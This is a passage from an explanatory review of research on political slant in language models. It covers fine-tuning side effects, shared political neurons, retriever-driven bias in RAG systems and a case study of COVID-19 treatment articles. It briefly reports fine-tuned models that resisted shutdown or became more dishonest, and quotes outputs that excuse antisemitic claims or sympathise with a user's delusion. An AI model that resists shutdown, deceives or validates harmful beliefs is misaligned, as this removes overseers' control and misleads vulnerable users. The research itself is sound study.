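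Some individual answers are still disturbing. When a user asked the right-leaning business model about the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, an antisemitic forgery, it replied that the text "hit a nerve" and that much of what people call antisemitism is merely criticism of powerful Jews. A developer who read the 62 training answers about bonds and pricing would have no reason to expect this reply.

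### Changing only the tone

The food-safety datasets come closest to separating style from content. Claude answered 100 questions in three voices: a scientist, a believer in pseudoscience, and a polished wellness magazine that gets its facts right. The wellness answers use terms like "food integrity" and "wholesome" where the scientific ones describe enzymes and growth rates.

The researchers tested the resulting models with 40 messages from users who described dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up chemotherapy. A judge scored how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 (endorsing the belief) to 1 (correcting it firmly).

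| Model | Pushback |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.74 |
| Scientific food safety | 0.82 |
| Food safety in a wellness tone | 0.58 |
| Pseudoscientific food safety | 0.10 |

The wellness tone lowered pushback by 0.24 compared with the scientific answers, which cover the same questions. On the judge's scale, 0.74 counts as clear pushback and 0.58 as gentle correction. When a user blamed intrusive thoughts on a new 5G tower, the original model corrected the mistake. The wellness model sympathised and called the wish to take "decisive action" completely understandable.

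The researchers say that the wellness answers keep the content of the scientific ones and change the tone, but in their published example the content differs too. In response to a question about how temperature affects bacteria in food, the scientific version discusses acidity and warns that *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator. The wellness version doesn't mention *Listeria* or the refrigerator risk, and it adds advice on thermometers and parties, written as though from personal experience. Some of the effect could therefore come from which facts the answers include. A stricter test would use the same facts in both versions of each answer and change only the wording.

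The same models also gave more credulous answers on unrelated subjects, according to a judge that scored them from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). The wellness model's score rose by 0.48 on health, 0.53 on architecture, and even 0.27 on hobbies and games. These results are weaker evidence than the pushback scores because the judge was told to count warm, wellness-style language as a sign of credulity, so a model that had learned only the tone would score higher without accepting any false claims.

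Accurate but promotional text had a similar effect on pushback. A model trained on 50 examples of supplement marketing, with every claim backed by research, scored 0.59. Wellness language is not the only possible cause, though, since the model trained on right-leaning business text scored even lower, at 0.51, and it is unclear why.

The economics data allow a cleaner comparison of registers because Claude had instructions to keep every argument when it rewrote the academic answers in a conversational style. The conversational version produced a smaller shift to the right in the judge's scores (0.13, compared with 0.20 for the academic version). But when the models only had to pick an option, the conversational version had the larger effect, reducing left-leaning choices by 37 percentage points, compared with 27 for the academic version. A conversational tone may make slanted prose sound milder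 without making the model's choices more moderate.

### The inferred author

Why would an opinion about taxes affect an opinion about prisons? One explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would. A simplified version treats the model as a weighted mixture of possible authors *a*:

*P*(answer | question) = Σ *P*(*a* | training answers) × *P*(answer | question, *a*).

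Suppose a free-market economist would be four times as likely as a left-wing economist to write each of the training answers. If the answers were independent, the free-market economist would be about a million times (4¹⁰) as likely to write a given set of ten. Further answers would then add little information about the author, which would help explain why datasets of 50 or 100 answers can have such wide effects.

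*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, it began to behave as though it were living in the 19th century. The names don't include a date, but an old-fashioned naturalist would be likely to use them.

The music datasets fit this explanation too. In one pair, the answers to 100 casual questions favour country music in one dataset and pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. The country-music model moved 0.22 to the right on average across the ten categories, slightly more than the model trained on right-leaning economics. On the German voting questionnaire, the original model's answers most closely matched the Greens' positions, while the country-music model's most closely matched those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament.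 However, at least one training answer hints at the writer's values as well as their taste, recommending music for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

Another dataset imitates a snobbish professor of classical music, a character who is neither clearly left-wing nor clearly right-wing. The model trained on it moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08). These opposite shifts suggest that fine-tuning does not just move a model along a single line from left to right. The right-leaning economics model was also selective, engaging with race science presented in academic language but resisting conspiracy theories.

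The models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose the physical direction "right", and to prefer clockwise to anticlockwise and starboard to port. They chose these options about 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model. These preferences don't follow from free-market views, and the researchers suspect they come from a shallow association between words. Such associations might also contribute to the political shifts.

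The few-shot results also count against the simplest version of the explanation, that fine-tuning only provides clues about who is speaking. Given five right-leaning answers in its prompt, the model answered new economics questions much as the fine-tuned one did, so it had apparently identified the author, but it did not apply that author's views to other topics. Fine-tuning must therefore do something more. It may also weaken the habits that a model learned in its original post-training.

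### Shared political neurons

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the connection between topics in the activity of individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a model. The researchers used four small models from the Llama and Qwen families and the six-topic dataset from Chen and colleagues. For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right, then compared neuron activity in the two copies. About 4.35% of neurons differed strongly on all six topics, and the researchers call these general political neurons. Another 0.65% were specific to particular topics.

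When researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model as it wrote its answers, the answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on the topic in question.

This is causal evidence that opinion shifts spread between topics partly through shared components. But there were almost seven times as many general neurons as topic-specific ones, so the general neurons' wider effect may partly reflect their number. Most of the political neurons were also in the layers nearest the model's output, where they might control partisan wording as much as opinion.

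When Zhang and colleagues froze the general neurons during fine-tuning, the spread to other topics fell by about 20% on average. Most of the spread remained, so other parts of the model must also be able to produce it. Neither this result nor the copying experiment shows that the shared neurons represent an author, since they could equally represent a general association among left-leaning positions or among right-leaning ones.

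Ye and colleagues list three competing explanations from earlier research for such side effects: the model adopts a persona, it learns from the data without any special mechanism, or the geometry of its internal representations links one behaviour to another. These explanations may overlap. A model that associates old bird names with other 19th-century writing would behave much like one that had inferred that the author was from the 19th century. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* states in its workshop slides that the models seem to adopt specific personas but that the mechanism is not yet known.

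### Do narrow datasets exaggerate the effect?

The main objection to these experiments is that they are artificial. When a model is trained on nothing but 200 answers with the same slant, shown four times each, little in the training preserves its usual views. Minder and colleagues (2026) argue that training on such narrow data does not realistically represent full training, and they recommend mixing in ordinary examples.

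Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat tested this by adding 200 everyday and programming questions to each set of 200 academic economics answers. The leftward shift fell by about half, to 0.10, but remained significant in all ten categories. The rightward shift fell to about 0.02 and remained significant in only two. The original GPT-4.1 wrote the added answers, so training on them may also have taught the model to keep responding as it did before. Either way, the objection is strong for right-leaning data and weaker for left-leaning data.

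A replication on Google's Gemma 3 12B, an open model, also produced smaller effects. Fine-tuning on left-leaning economics moved its answers 0.09 to the left, and fine-tuning on right-leaning economics moved them 0.04 to the right. The researchers describe this as consistent with their main result, but balanced economics moved Gemma 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning version did. With the balanced set as the control, the judge's scores therefore show leftward transfer but no rightward transfer. In the forced-choice test, however, the three models were in the expected order.

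Human-written text can have similar effects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on published explanations from American think tanks, 147 from three organisations on the right and 92 from two on the left. The right-leaning set moved answers 0.07 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved them 0.11 to the left. The share of highly extreme answers on the right-wing and left-wing prompts rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after training on the right-leaning text and to 5.1% after training on the left-leaning text. But think tanks write openly about politics, and the left-leaning set included gun policy and immigration, so some of the test topics also appeared in the training text. The two sets also covered different subjects, and neither had a balanced version.

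The workplace dataset resembles something a company might use. It has about 50 questions and answers on topics such as hiring, office attendance and pronouns, written in the voice of a human resources consultant. The model trained on it moved 0.15 to the left, about 90% as far as the one trained on 200 left-leaning academic answers. The workplace answers often attribute problems to unfair systems and recommend more inclusive policies, so a leftward shift is not very surprising, but it extended well beyond workplace topics.

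Ye and colleagues report that business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after its release. The finding helped Anthropic improve the training of its next model. The case concerns dishonesty rather than political slant, but it shows that narrow data can cause side effects even within a large company's full training process.

Reading fine-tuning data beforehand may not reveal its side effects. Ye and colleagues used automated searches to find 6,575 small datasets that looked fairly ordinary but caused one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or speaking as if from the 19th century. Machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 of these datasets and picked a behaviour that the dataset caused in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best language model scored 86%, in large part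 because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets caused.

The search deliberately looked for surprising datasets, so its results don't measure how common such datasets are in ordinary fine-tuning. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained a model on the same data again. But in 72% of cases, a dataset found with one small Qwen model caused the same behaviour in all five other Qwen and Llama models they tried.

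## How a retriever's choice of documents tilts the answer

A retriever chooses the documents a model reads before answering. A company can change the slant of the model's answers without any training by making the retriever choose different documents.

### Where slant enters

Suppose a resident asks a city's chatbot, "What does a congestion charge do?", and the retriever gives the language model the two articles whose vectors are most similar to the question's vector. The table shows invented similarity scores for this question and for a more pointed one.

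| Article | "What does a congestion charge do?" | "Does a congestion charge hurt small shops?" |
|---|---|---|
| Transport ministry on faster journeys | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Newspaper report on both sides | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Shop owners' association on lost trade | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The model receives the newspaper report with either question, but the plain question also retrieves the ministry's article, while the pointed one retrieves the shop owners' article instead. Because the cut-off falls after second place, a gap of 0.01 between second and third place decides whether the model receives an article at all.

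Slant can also come from the document store, which may be a company's own files or, for chatbots with web search, the live web. If most of the stored articles oppose a policy, most of the top results probably will too. The embedder may place one side's articles closer to a neutral question. A system that passes several documents to the model may pick them all from the same side. Any of these slants can reinforce or offset the model's own.

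### Scoring each component

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured the slant of the components separately and then together. They used the same score throughout:

bias = (number of conservative items − number of liberal items) / number of items.

The score runs from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative), and an item that expresses both views or neither counts as zero. LLM bias is the score of the model's answers when it is given no documents. Embedder bias is the score of the top-ranked document for each question, so it includes any slant in the document store. RAG bias is the score of the model's answers when it is given that document.

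The test had 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. One asked how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. The liberal answer was that an increase would raise living standards for low-paid workers, and the conservative answer was that it would eliminate jobs and hurt small businesses. The documents came from a collection of political writing that included news articles, social media posts and congressional newsletters.

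The standard embedder, a small model called GTE-base, had a bias of −0.43. The table shows the scores of six language models with and without the documents it retrieved.

| Model | Alone | With the top document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 |

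Kim and colleagues relate the scores with a simple equation:

RAG bias = *s* × embedder bias + LLM bias + error.

The sensitivity, *s*, measures how much the answers' slant changes when the documents' slant changes. At *s* = 0 the documents' slant has no effect on the answers, and at *s* = 1 it carries over fully into them. The error term covers other influences, such as the quality and relevance of the documents.

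For Llama 405B, the equation becomes

−0.47 = *s* × (−0.43) − 0.81 + error,

so the error must be 0.34 + 0.43*s*. Retrieval moderated the model's answers even though the documents leaned the same way as the model. If *s* is zero or more, the first two terms can only give −0.81 or something further left, so the error term has to supply at least 0.34. Without it, an *s* of 0.5 would predict a score of −1.03, which is lower than the scale allows.

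This error is systematic, since the other two Llama models and Mistral also need a positive one, of at least 0.29 to 0.39. One likely reason is that these models had little room to move left. A score of −0.81 means choosing the liberal answer about 90% of the time, so a conservative document can change the result much more than a liberal one can. If 70 of 100 documents are liberal and 30 are conservative, a model that always gives the answer its document favors will score −0.40, however liberal its answers were before.

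In all six rows of the table, the score with retrieval lies between the model's own score and the embedder's −0.43, which looks more like an average of the two than a sum. The prompt may also have contributed to the change, because the instruction to answer "based on the CONTEXT" was included only when the models had a document. Testing a neutral document on the same topic would have shown how much of the change came from simply having a document.

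The equation therefore cannot predict a system's slant from the slant of its parts, because the error term is known only after someone has measured the whole system. Kim and colleagues found that even knowing the exact bias of the embedder and the model was not enough to tell whether combining them would increase or reduce the slant. They present the equation as a simple relationship with interpretable parameters, and it is more useful for describing how a particular system responds when its documents change.

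### Offsetting a slanted model

To test that response, the researchers retrained GTE-base to give conservative documents higher similarity scores and liberal ones lower scores. They made 60 versions for politics and 60 for a parallel experiment on gender. From each group they chose 20 that covered the full range of slant and connected each to all six language models.

For every model, RAG bias rose roughly linearly with embedder bias, though the slope varied. The researchers calculated that the answers would balance at an embedder bias of +0.53 for Mistral and +0.40 for Llama 8B, so only documents that leaned clearly conservative could offset these models' liberal slant.

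Llama 405B needed an embedder bias of only +0.04 for its political answers to show no net slant. The embedder, which has 109 million weights, therefore offset the slant of a model almost 4,000 times its size, but on politics it did so with nearly balanced documents. A straight line from this point to the original result (−0.47 at an embedder bias of −0.43) has a slope of about 1. The error term would then be about 0.77, almost cancelling the model's own bias of −0.81. On this rough estimate, Llama 405B's answers had about the same slant as the documents it was given. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions better, including the instruction to use the document.

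The method failed on an additional model, Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong liberal slant and such low sensitivity that no embedder could balance its answers. Choosing at random among the top three or top eight documents did not help either, because most of them leaned the same way. Retraining also made some embedders slightly worse at finding relevant documents. On a standard test, the original embedder scored 0.526, and the versions that balanced the political answers scored between 0.481 and 0.526.

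The researchers also varied the mix of documents in the store, using 2,564 political documents they had already labelled. With the original embedder and the one that balanced the answers, RAG bias rose linearly with the share of conservative documents. With a heavily retrained embedder, the relationship was no longer linear. A slightly uneven split barely affected the balanced system, so a company might not need a new embedder each time it adds a few files.

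These scores depend on labels that people often dispute. When three annotators sorted political documents into left, centre and right, pairs of them agreed only 64% of the time. The language model that labelled the documents agreed with them 60% of the time. The models also had to pick a side, as in many political questionnaires.

Real systems usually supply the model with several documents at once. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation to two, three or five documents, with a separate weight for each position in the ranking. They combined LLM bias and error into a single number estimated from the results, which avoids the problem with Llama 405B. They left the embedder unchanged and controlled the documents' slant more precisely by setting the probability of taking a liberal or conservative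 document at each position.

The fitted equation predicted the slant from untested mixes of documents in 17 of 24 settings (12 on politics and 12 on gender). On politics, it explained 90% to 99% of the variation. Llama 8B and Gemma 2 9B depended most on the documents at the top of the list, while Qwen 2.5 7B weighted positions more evenly. In the gender settings with five documents, some positions had negative weights, so a document there pushed answers away from its own side. The equation assumes that each document influences the answer independently, so the negative weights may mean that documents interact.

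Ordinary retrieval from an evenly split store again moderated the most slanted models. Llama 8B's score moved from −0.72 to −0.30 with one document and −0.25 with five. Retrieval also moderated Mistral's answers, although its overall score moved from −0.23 to −0.32 with one document. Without documents, Mistral had refused to answer 65.5% of the questions, and refusals count as zero. Its original score on the questions it did answer was about −0.65.

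### Left-worded and right-worded queries

These experiments used neutral questions, but people often reveal their politics when they ask about a political subject. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes which articles the retriever returns. They tested five embedders and BM25, an older method that matches keywords, on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets on each story.

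A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with one query for a left-leaning reader and one for a right-leaning reader. Both were about the same aspect of the same article, such as fairness or economics. In one pair about raising the US minimum wage to $10.10, the left-leaning query was whether this was a fair way to reduce inequality and lift people out of poverty, and the right-leaning query was whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

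For each query, the researchers subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the share of right-leaning ones. With all six retrievers, right-leaning queries returned more right-leaning sets of articles. The average gap between the two queries was small, at 0.023 to 0.045, with OpenAI's embedder and BM25 at the upper end. This is equivalent to swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in roughly one in nine to one in four lists.

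Particular words did not explain most of the gap, which remained significant for every retriever after the researchers controlled for how typical each query's vocabulary was of the left or the right. A simple classifier could also usually identify a query as left-leaning or right-leaning from an embedder's vector. This shows that the vector contains information about political leaning that could affect the ranking, but not that it does.

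Real questions produced larger gaps. The researchers collected 2,552 questions from two Reddit forums, AskALiberal and AskConservatives, and used language models to infer each writer's politics. Among relevant articles, the gap was between 0.07 and 0.20. But these questions were not in matched pairs, and liberals and conservatives may ask about different subjects. Only 40% of the lists contained any relevant article. When the researchers counted all ten articles in each list, the gap was at most about 0.06. When they also accounted for vocabulary, the gap was significant for only three of the six retrievers.

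Some of this sensitivity is useful. A person who asks about job losses presumably wants articles about job losses, and right-leaning outlets may cover them more. The study examined only the list of articles, so it does not show how much the answers would change. If a model passed on the documents' slant in full, the paired queries would shift its answers by only a few hundredths on Kim and colleagues' scale. The wording may affect answers more directly than through retrieval, because the model receives the question as well as the articles. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that politically loaded terms caused substantial shifts without retrieval.

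A system could rewrite each question in neutral words before searching. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of such fixes by separating biases in how a query matches a document from biases in how the embedder represents the document. Rewriting the question doesn't address the second kind because it leaves the document's vector unchanged.

### Unbalanced sets of documents

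Even an accurate document store can slant answers if it holds more material on one side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. They added model-written documents that argued for one side using claims from real sources. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after resolving disagreements, judged all 252 to be supported by their sources and clearly one-sided.

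A language model labelled each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. On average, the added documents made up 6.4% to 18.9% of the debate material on each topic.

| Share of added documents | All in favour | All against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
| 11.9% | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| 14.4% | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 18.9% | +0.37 | −0.33 |

These answers came from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored +0.04 without the added documents. Equal amounts of material on opposite sides moved the answers in opposite directions, so extra material alone cannot explain the results. Four other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, also shifted towards the side with more documents.

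The retriever increased the imbalance. When added documents arguing in favour made up 18.9% of the debate material, they filled 35% of the five places in the model's input. The added documents were all of similar length and written for the experiment, so ordinary one-sided articles might not rank as highly. The prompt also included instructions to use only the documents and not to refuse, which probably increased the documents' influence.

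The documents contained no false claims to remove, so the researchers tried changing the mix. A small classifier labelled the top 20 documents by stance, and the system chose two in favour, two against and one neutral, searching further down the ranking if it ran short. They compared this with warning the model that the documents might be unbalanced and asking it to weigh the best evidence on each side. The table shows the results at the highest share of added documents.

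| What the model received | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five and the instruction | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Balanced five | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Balanced five and the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
| Five chosen for varied content | +0.20 | −0.15 |

Balancing the documents worked much better than the instruction alone, which cannot supply arguments missing from the input. Using both brought the average slant close to zero. Choosing documents with varied content let in slightly fewer of the added documents than balancing did, but it left a larger slant when those documents argued against. Documents with varied content can still all argue for the same side. When the added documents argued in favour, the difference in slant between the two methods was small enough to be due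 to chance.

An average near zero could hide one-sided answers that cancel out, but ratings of individual answers are somewhat reassuring. When the researchers used both balancing and the instruction on the original store, the average rating a language model gave for coverage of the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Ratings for accuracy and support from sources barely changed. Two human raters also saw better coverage in a smaller sample.

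Balancing depends on having documents from each side and labelling them correctly. On the birth control question, the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50, so the system added a third document in favour. In another case, documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. The classifier mistook two of them for opposition to the machines, so the model received four documents in favour and none against.

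Retrieving equal numbers of documents for each side can also mislead, since two articles for and two against a link between vaccines and autism would make a settled question look open. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions without a widely accepted answer, but a general chatbot would first have to decide which questions those are. Even then, the model must condense the documents into a few sentences, and, as Lai and colleagues point out, the facts it chooses determine whose framing the answer keeps.

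## A case study of retrieved articles on COVID-19 treatments

Yang and colleagues knew which side their added documents took because a language model had written them to take assigned positions. Real medical articles aren't labeled this way, and few take an explicit position. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, looked for slant in the vocabulary of research on COVID-19 treatments, then tested whether language models reproduced it in their answers. Many of the articles concern hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors promoted early in the pandemic but health agencies later advised against using for COVID-19.

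The researchers' evidence supports the claim that models' answers resemble the articles the models were told to use. This is narrower than their conclusion that the answers align with the ideology of the articles the models retrieve.

### From articles to word pairs

The collection has about 1,100 academic articles from 2020 to 2022. A follow-up paper, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), divides them into 116 "controversial" articles, which promote treatments that health regulators had not approved, and 991 "endorsed" ones, which follow international scientific standards. The controversial articles came from sources such as the journal Cureus, a website about hydroxychloroquine, and Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers. The endorsed ones came from LitCovid, a database run by the US National Institutes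 of Health.

The researchers used lexical multidimensional analysis to find patterns in these articles. *Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Berber Sardinha and Fitzsimmons-Doolan, 2025) explains the method, which extends a technique that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s. The method is based on the assumption that texts that present a subject in the same way also share groups of words, even if no single word identifies them. Salari and colleagues applied it in five steps.

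1. **Keywords.** A program found words that were unusually common in one group of articles compared with the other. There were 553 for the controversial articles and 1,345 for the endorsed ones.
2. **Word pairs.** For each keyword, the program looked for other content words up to four words away. It scored each pair by

   *D* = 14 + log₂[2*f*(*x*, *y*) / (*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*))],

   where *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) are the frequencies of the two words and *f*(*x*, *y*) is how often they occur near each other. The researchers kept the top 500 pairs from each group with a score of at least 7. Two words that each occur 1,000 times reach that score if they occur near each other eight times.
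3. **Correlations.** The program recorded whether each of the 1,000 pairs was present in each article. It then calculated how strongly every pair's presence went with every other pair's, using a correlation designed for yes-or-no data (the tetrachoric correlation).
4. **Factor analysis.** This step summarises the table of correlations with a few underlying factors. In simplified form,

   tendency of pair *j* to occur in article *i* ≈ Σₖ *λ*ⱼₖ *F*ᵢₖ,

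   where *F*ᵢₖ is the article's score on factor *k* and the loading *λ*ⱼₖ is the strength of the link between the pair and that factor. The researchers kept five factors.
5. **Labels.** An expert read the articles with the highest and lowest scores on each factor and described what they had in common. A factor with a label is a dimension, and its two ends are its poles.

The first four steps are mostly mechanical, but the last depends on the reader. Berber Sardinha and Fitzsimmons-Doolan call it "inherently subjective" and recommend that several people do it together, because vocabulary can identify a debate without showing which side a text is on. In their example, which uses posts about climate change on GETTR, a conservative social network, one factor grouped words such as "temperature", "earth" and "scientist", which could easily have come from a climate scientist. An analyst could tell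 that the posts were dismissing climate activism as alarmism only by reading them and noticing words such as "hoax" further down the list.

Berber Sardinha and Fitzsimmons-Doolan also advise using at least five texts per variable. With 1,000 word pairs as variables, that would mean 5,000 articles. Salari and colleagues had roughly one article per pair, so a different sample might have produced noticeably different factors.

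### Six poles, but fewer ideologies

The researchers used the three of the five dimensions whose poles overlapped most clearly with one group of articles. The table gives their names for the six poles, shortened versions of the expert's descriptions, and two of the most typical word pairs from the follow-up.

| Pole | Group | Description | Typical word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed Treatments | Controversial | Hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs reduce deaths | ventilation + mechanical, discharged + patients |
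| Broad Focus | Endorsed | The pandemic affected mental health | media + social, anxiety + depression |
| Research Ethics | Endorsed | Standards for publication, data, liability and translation | translation + omissions, reliability + warrant |
| Comparative Treatment Analysis | Controversial | Comparisons of treatments show that questionable drugs work | hydroxychloroquine + azithromycin, trial + randomized |
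| Statistical Rigor | Controversial | Seemingly rigorous statistics show that the drugs reduce deaths | interval + prolongation, adjusted + mortality |
| Dissemination of Science | Endorsed | Researchers should share and discuss data | online + supplementary, declarations + ethics |

Each dimension has two poles in this order, so Disputed Treatments is paired with Broad Focus. These are hardly opposing views, since a doctor could promote hydroxychloroquine and also worry about loneliness among teenagers. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that opposite poles need not be opposite ideologies.

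The choice of word pairs may explain why the analysis found topics. According to Berber Sardinha and Fitzsimmons-Doolan, the earlier studies that found ideologies used as variables words that modified or evaluated a chosen term, such as "migrant". Salari and colleagues included any content words that distinguished the two groups. The endorsed group ranges from the spread of the virus to online teaching, while the controversial group is mostly about drugs, so many of those words reflect differences in subject more than in attitude.

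The Research Ethics pole comes from standard publisher text. Its top word pairs closely match a legal notice that the publisher BMJ attaches to articles with supplementary files, such as *Immune-mediated inflammatory diseases after anti-SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, by Carubbi, Alunno and colleagues. In the notice, BMJ says that it does not warrant the reliability of translations and is not responsible for "omissions arising from translation and adaptation". The pair "peer + provenance" comes from another standard line, headed "Provenance and peer review". Seven of the pole's word pairs have the same loading, 1.40, as expected for words that nearly always appear together in a copied paragraph.

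This pole therefore largely reflects publishers' standard notices, not an ideology of research ethics. The Dissemination of Science pole looks similar, with pairs that suggest notices about online supplements, consent and ethics approval. Removing these notices before the analysis would have been an easy fix.

The other three poles do concern disputed treatments, but their words are still ambiguous. Any hospital study of COVID-19 might mention mechanical ventilation and discharged patients, even one that found hydroxychloroquine useless. The top pair on the Statistical Rigor pole, "interval + prolongation", refers to a heart rhythm disturbance that hydroxychloroquine can cause. The follow-up describes this pole's articles as playing down risks, and they may well do so, but an answer that warned patients about this side effect would use the same two words.

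### Questions, prompts and scores

For the retrieval experiment, the researchers took the five most typical articles from each pole, 30 in all. They wrote six questions per pole with the help of ChatGPT, and a linguist revised them. The questions for Disputed Treatments include whether hydroxychloroquine is effective when combined with azithromycin, an antibiotic. Those for Broad Focus include how to cope with anxiety and stress.

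Four models answered each question five times: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The retriever searched only articles from the question's own pole and supplied the three passages most similar to the question.

The researchers used two prompts. The plain one told the model to use only the retrieved text. The enhanced one described the pole's "ideology", listed its typical vocabulary, and told the model to write an answer that reflected both, using the articles and its own knowledge. The researchers also ran versions of both prompts without articles.

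They then joined all the answers for each pole into one text and used cosine similarity to compare it with that pole's reference articles. The semantic score compares embeddings, and the lexical score compares words weighted by TF-IDF. The next table gives the averages over the four models with the plain prompt.

| Pole | Semantic, without retrieval | Semantic, with retrieval | Lexical, without retrieval | Lexical, with retrieval |
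|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed Treatments | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Broad Focus | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Research Ethics | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Comparative Treatment Analysis | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Statistical Rigor | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Dissemination of Science | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Retrieval raised the semantic score in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and pole. The three exceptions were all at the Research Ethics pole, where a sensible answer about how countries handled the pandemic would not normally resemble a legal notice.

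The gap in average semantic score between answers with and without retrieval was about twice as large with the enhanced prompt as with the plain one. The enhanced prompt scored 0.836 with retrieval and 0.732 without, compared with 0.825 and 0.772 for the plain prompt. Salari and colleagues conclude that the enhanced prompt strengthens alignment with the articles. However, about four-fifths of the increase in the gap comes from lower scores without retrieval, and the rest from higher scores with it. For answers with retrieval at the Research Ethics pole, similarity to the articles fell from 0.78 to 0.74 when the prompt asked for that pole's ideology.

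The paper is also inconsistent about statistical significance. In the text, the effect of retrieval on semantic scores is significant only with the enhanced prompt, and the effect on lexical scores is significant with both prompts. In the results table, the semantic effect is marked as significant with both prompts and the lexical effect only with the enhanced prompt. The table also marks a p-value of 0.043 as not significant, although the stated threshold is 0.05. If the p-values are correct, all four effects meet that threshold, and retrieval did make the answers more similar to the articles.

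### Similarity without slant

A model that obeys an instruction to use only certain articles will write something that resembles them, which is what retrieval is meant to achieve. If the document store had held a drug regulator's leaflets on hydroxychloroquine, the answers would presumably have resembled the leaflets more, and nobody would have called that a transfer of ideology.

The comparison is also close to circular, because the retrieved passages came from the same pool of articles that served as the reference. A list of hospital procedures or an accurate summary of a passage on side effects would raise the score, so a high score does not show that an answer endorses the drug.

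The pattern across poles fits this simpler explanation. The semantic scores rose most, by 0.10, for Broad Focus, where the articles are about mental health and don't promote a disputed treatment. They rose by 0.07 for Disputed Treatments. If the scores mainly captured the spread of a contested medical view, the rise would probably have been larger for Disputed Treatments.

As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the instructions changed when the articles were added. The plain prompt told models to use their own "extensive knowledge" without retrieval, but forbade them to use that knowledge with retrieval. This ban may explain some of the rise in similarity, and it would also have kept facts that the articles omit out of the answers.

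The lexical score also has a technical problem. The researchers calculated the TF-IDF weights from only two texts at a time, the answers and the reference articles. Under the textbook formula, any word found in both texts would get a weight of log(2/2) = 0, so the similarity would always be zero. The software evidently used a modified formula that keeps shared words, which makes the score close to a comparison of plain word counts. Words such as "the" and "of" would then contribute a great deal unless the researchers removed them first, a step neither paper mentions for this measure. This could explain how answers written without any articles scored 0.87 against a pole made up largely of small print.

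A neutral control on the same topic would have helped with most of these problems. The researchers could have given the models endorsed articles about hydroxychloroquine, asked the same questions, and checked whether the answers recommended the drug less often. Instead, the two poles of a dimension almost always had different questions. One question, about how doctors assess the risk of severe illness, appears at both poles of the third dimension. Comparing those two sets of answers would have been informative, but the papers report only combined scores for each pole.

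Some of the study's findings hold despite these objections. Four models from three companies drew on the text they retrieved, and their answers moved closer to it at most poles. A clinic would be taking an obvious risk if it gave its chatbot only articles promoting hydroxychloroquine and told it to use nothing else, but this experiment did not measure how often such a chatbot would recommend the drug. Yang and colleagues' stance labels provide better evidence on that kind of question.

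Lexical multidimensional analysis may also be more useful for examining a document store than for scoring answers. It grouped the articles on disputed drugs together and happened to reveal a publisher's notice that was taking up space in the data. A person would still have to read the articles to identify their arguments.

### Two answers about hydroxychloroquine

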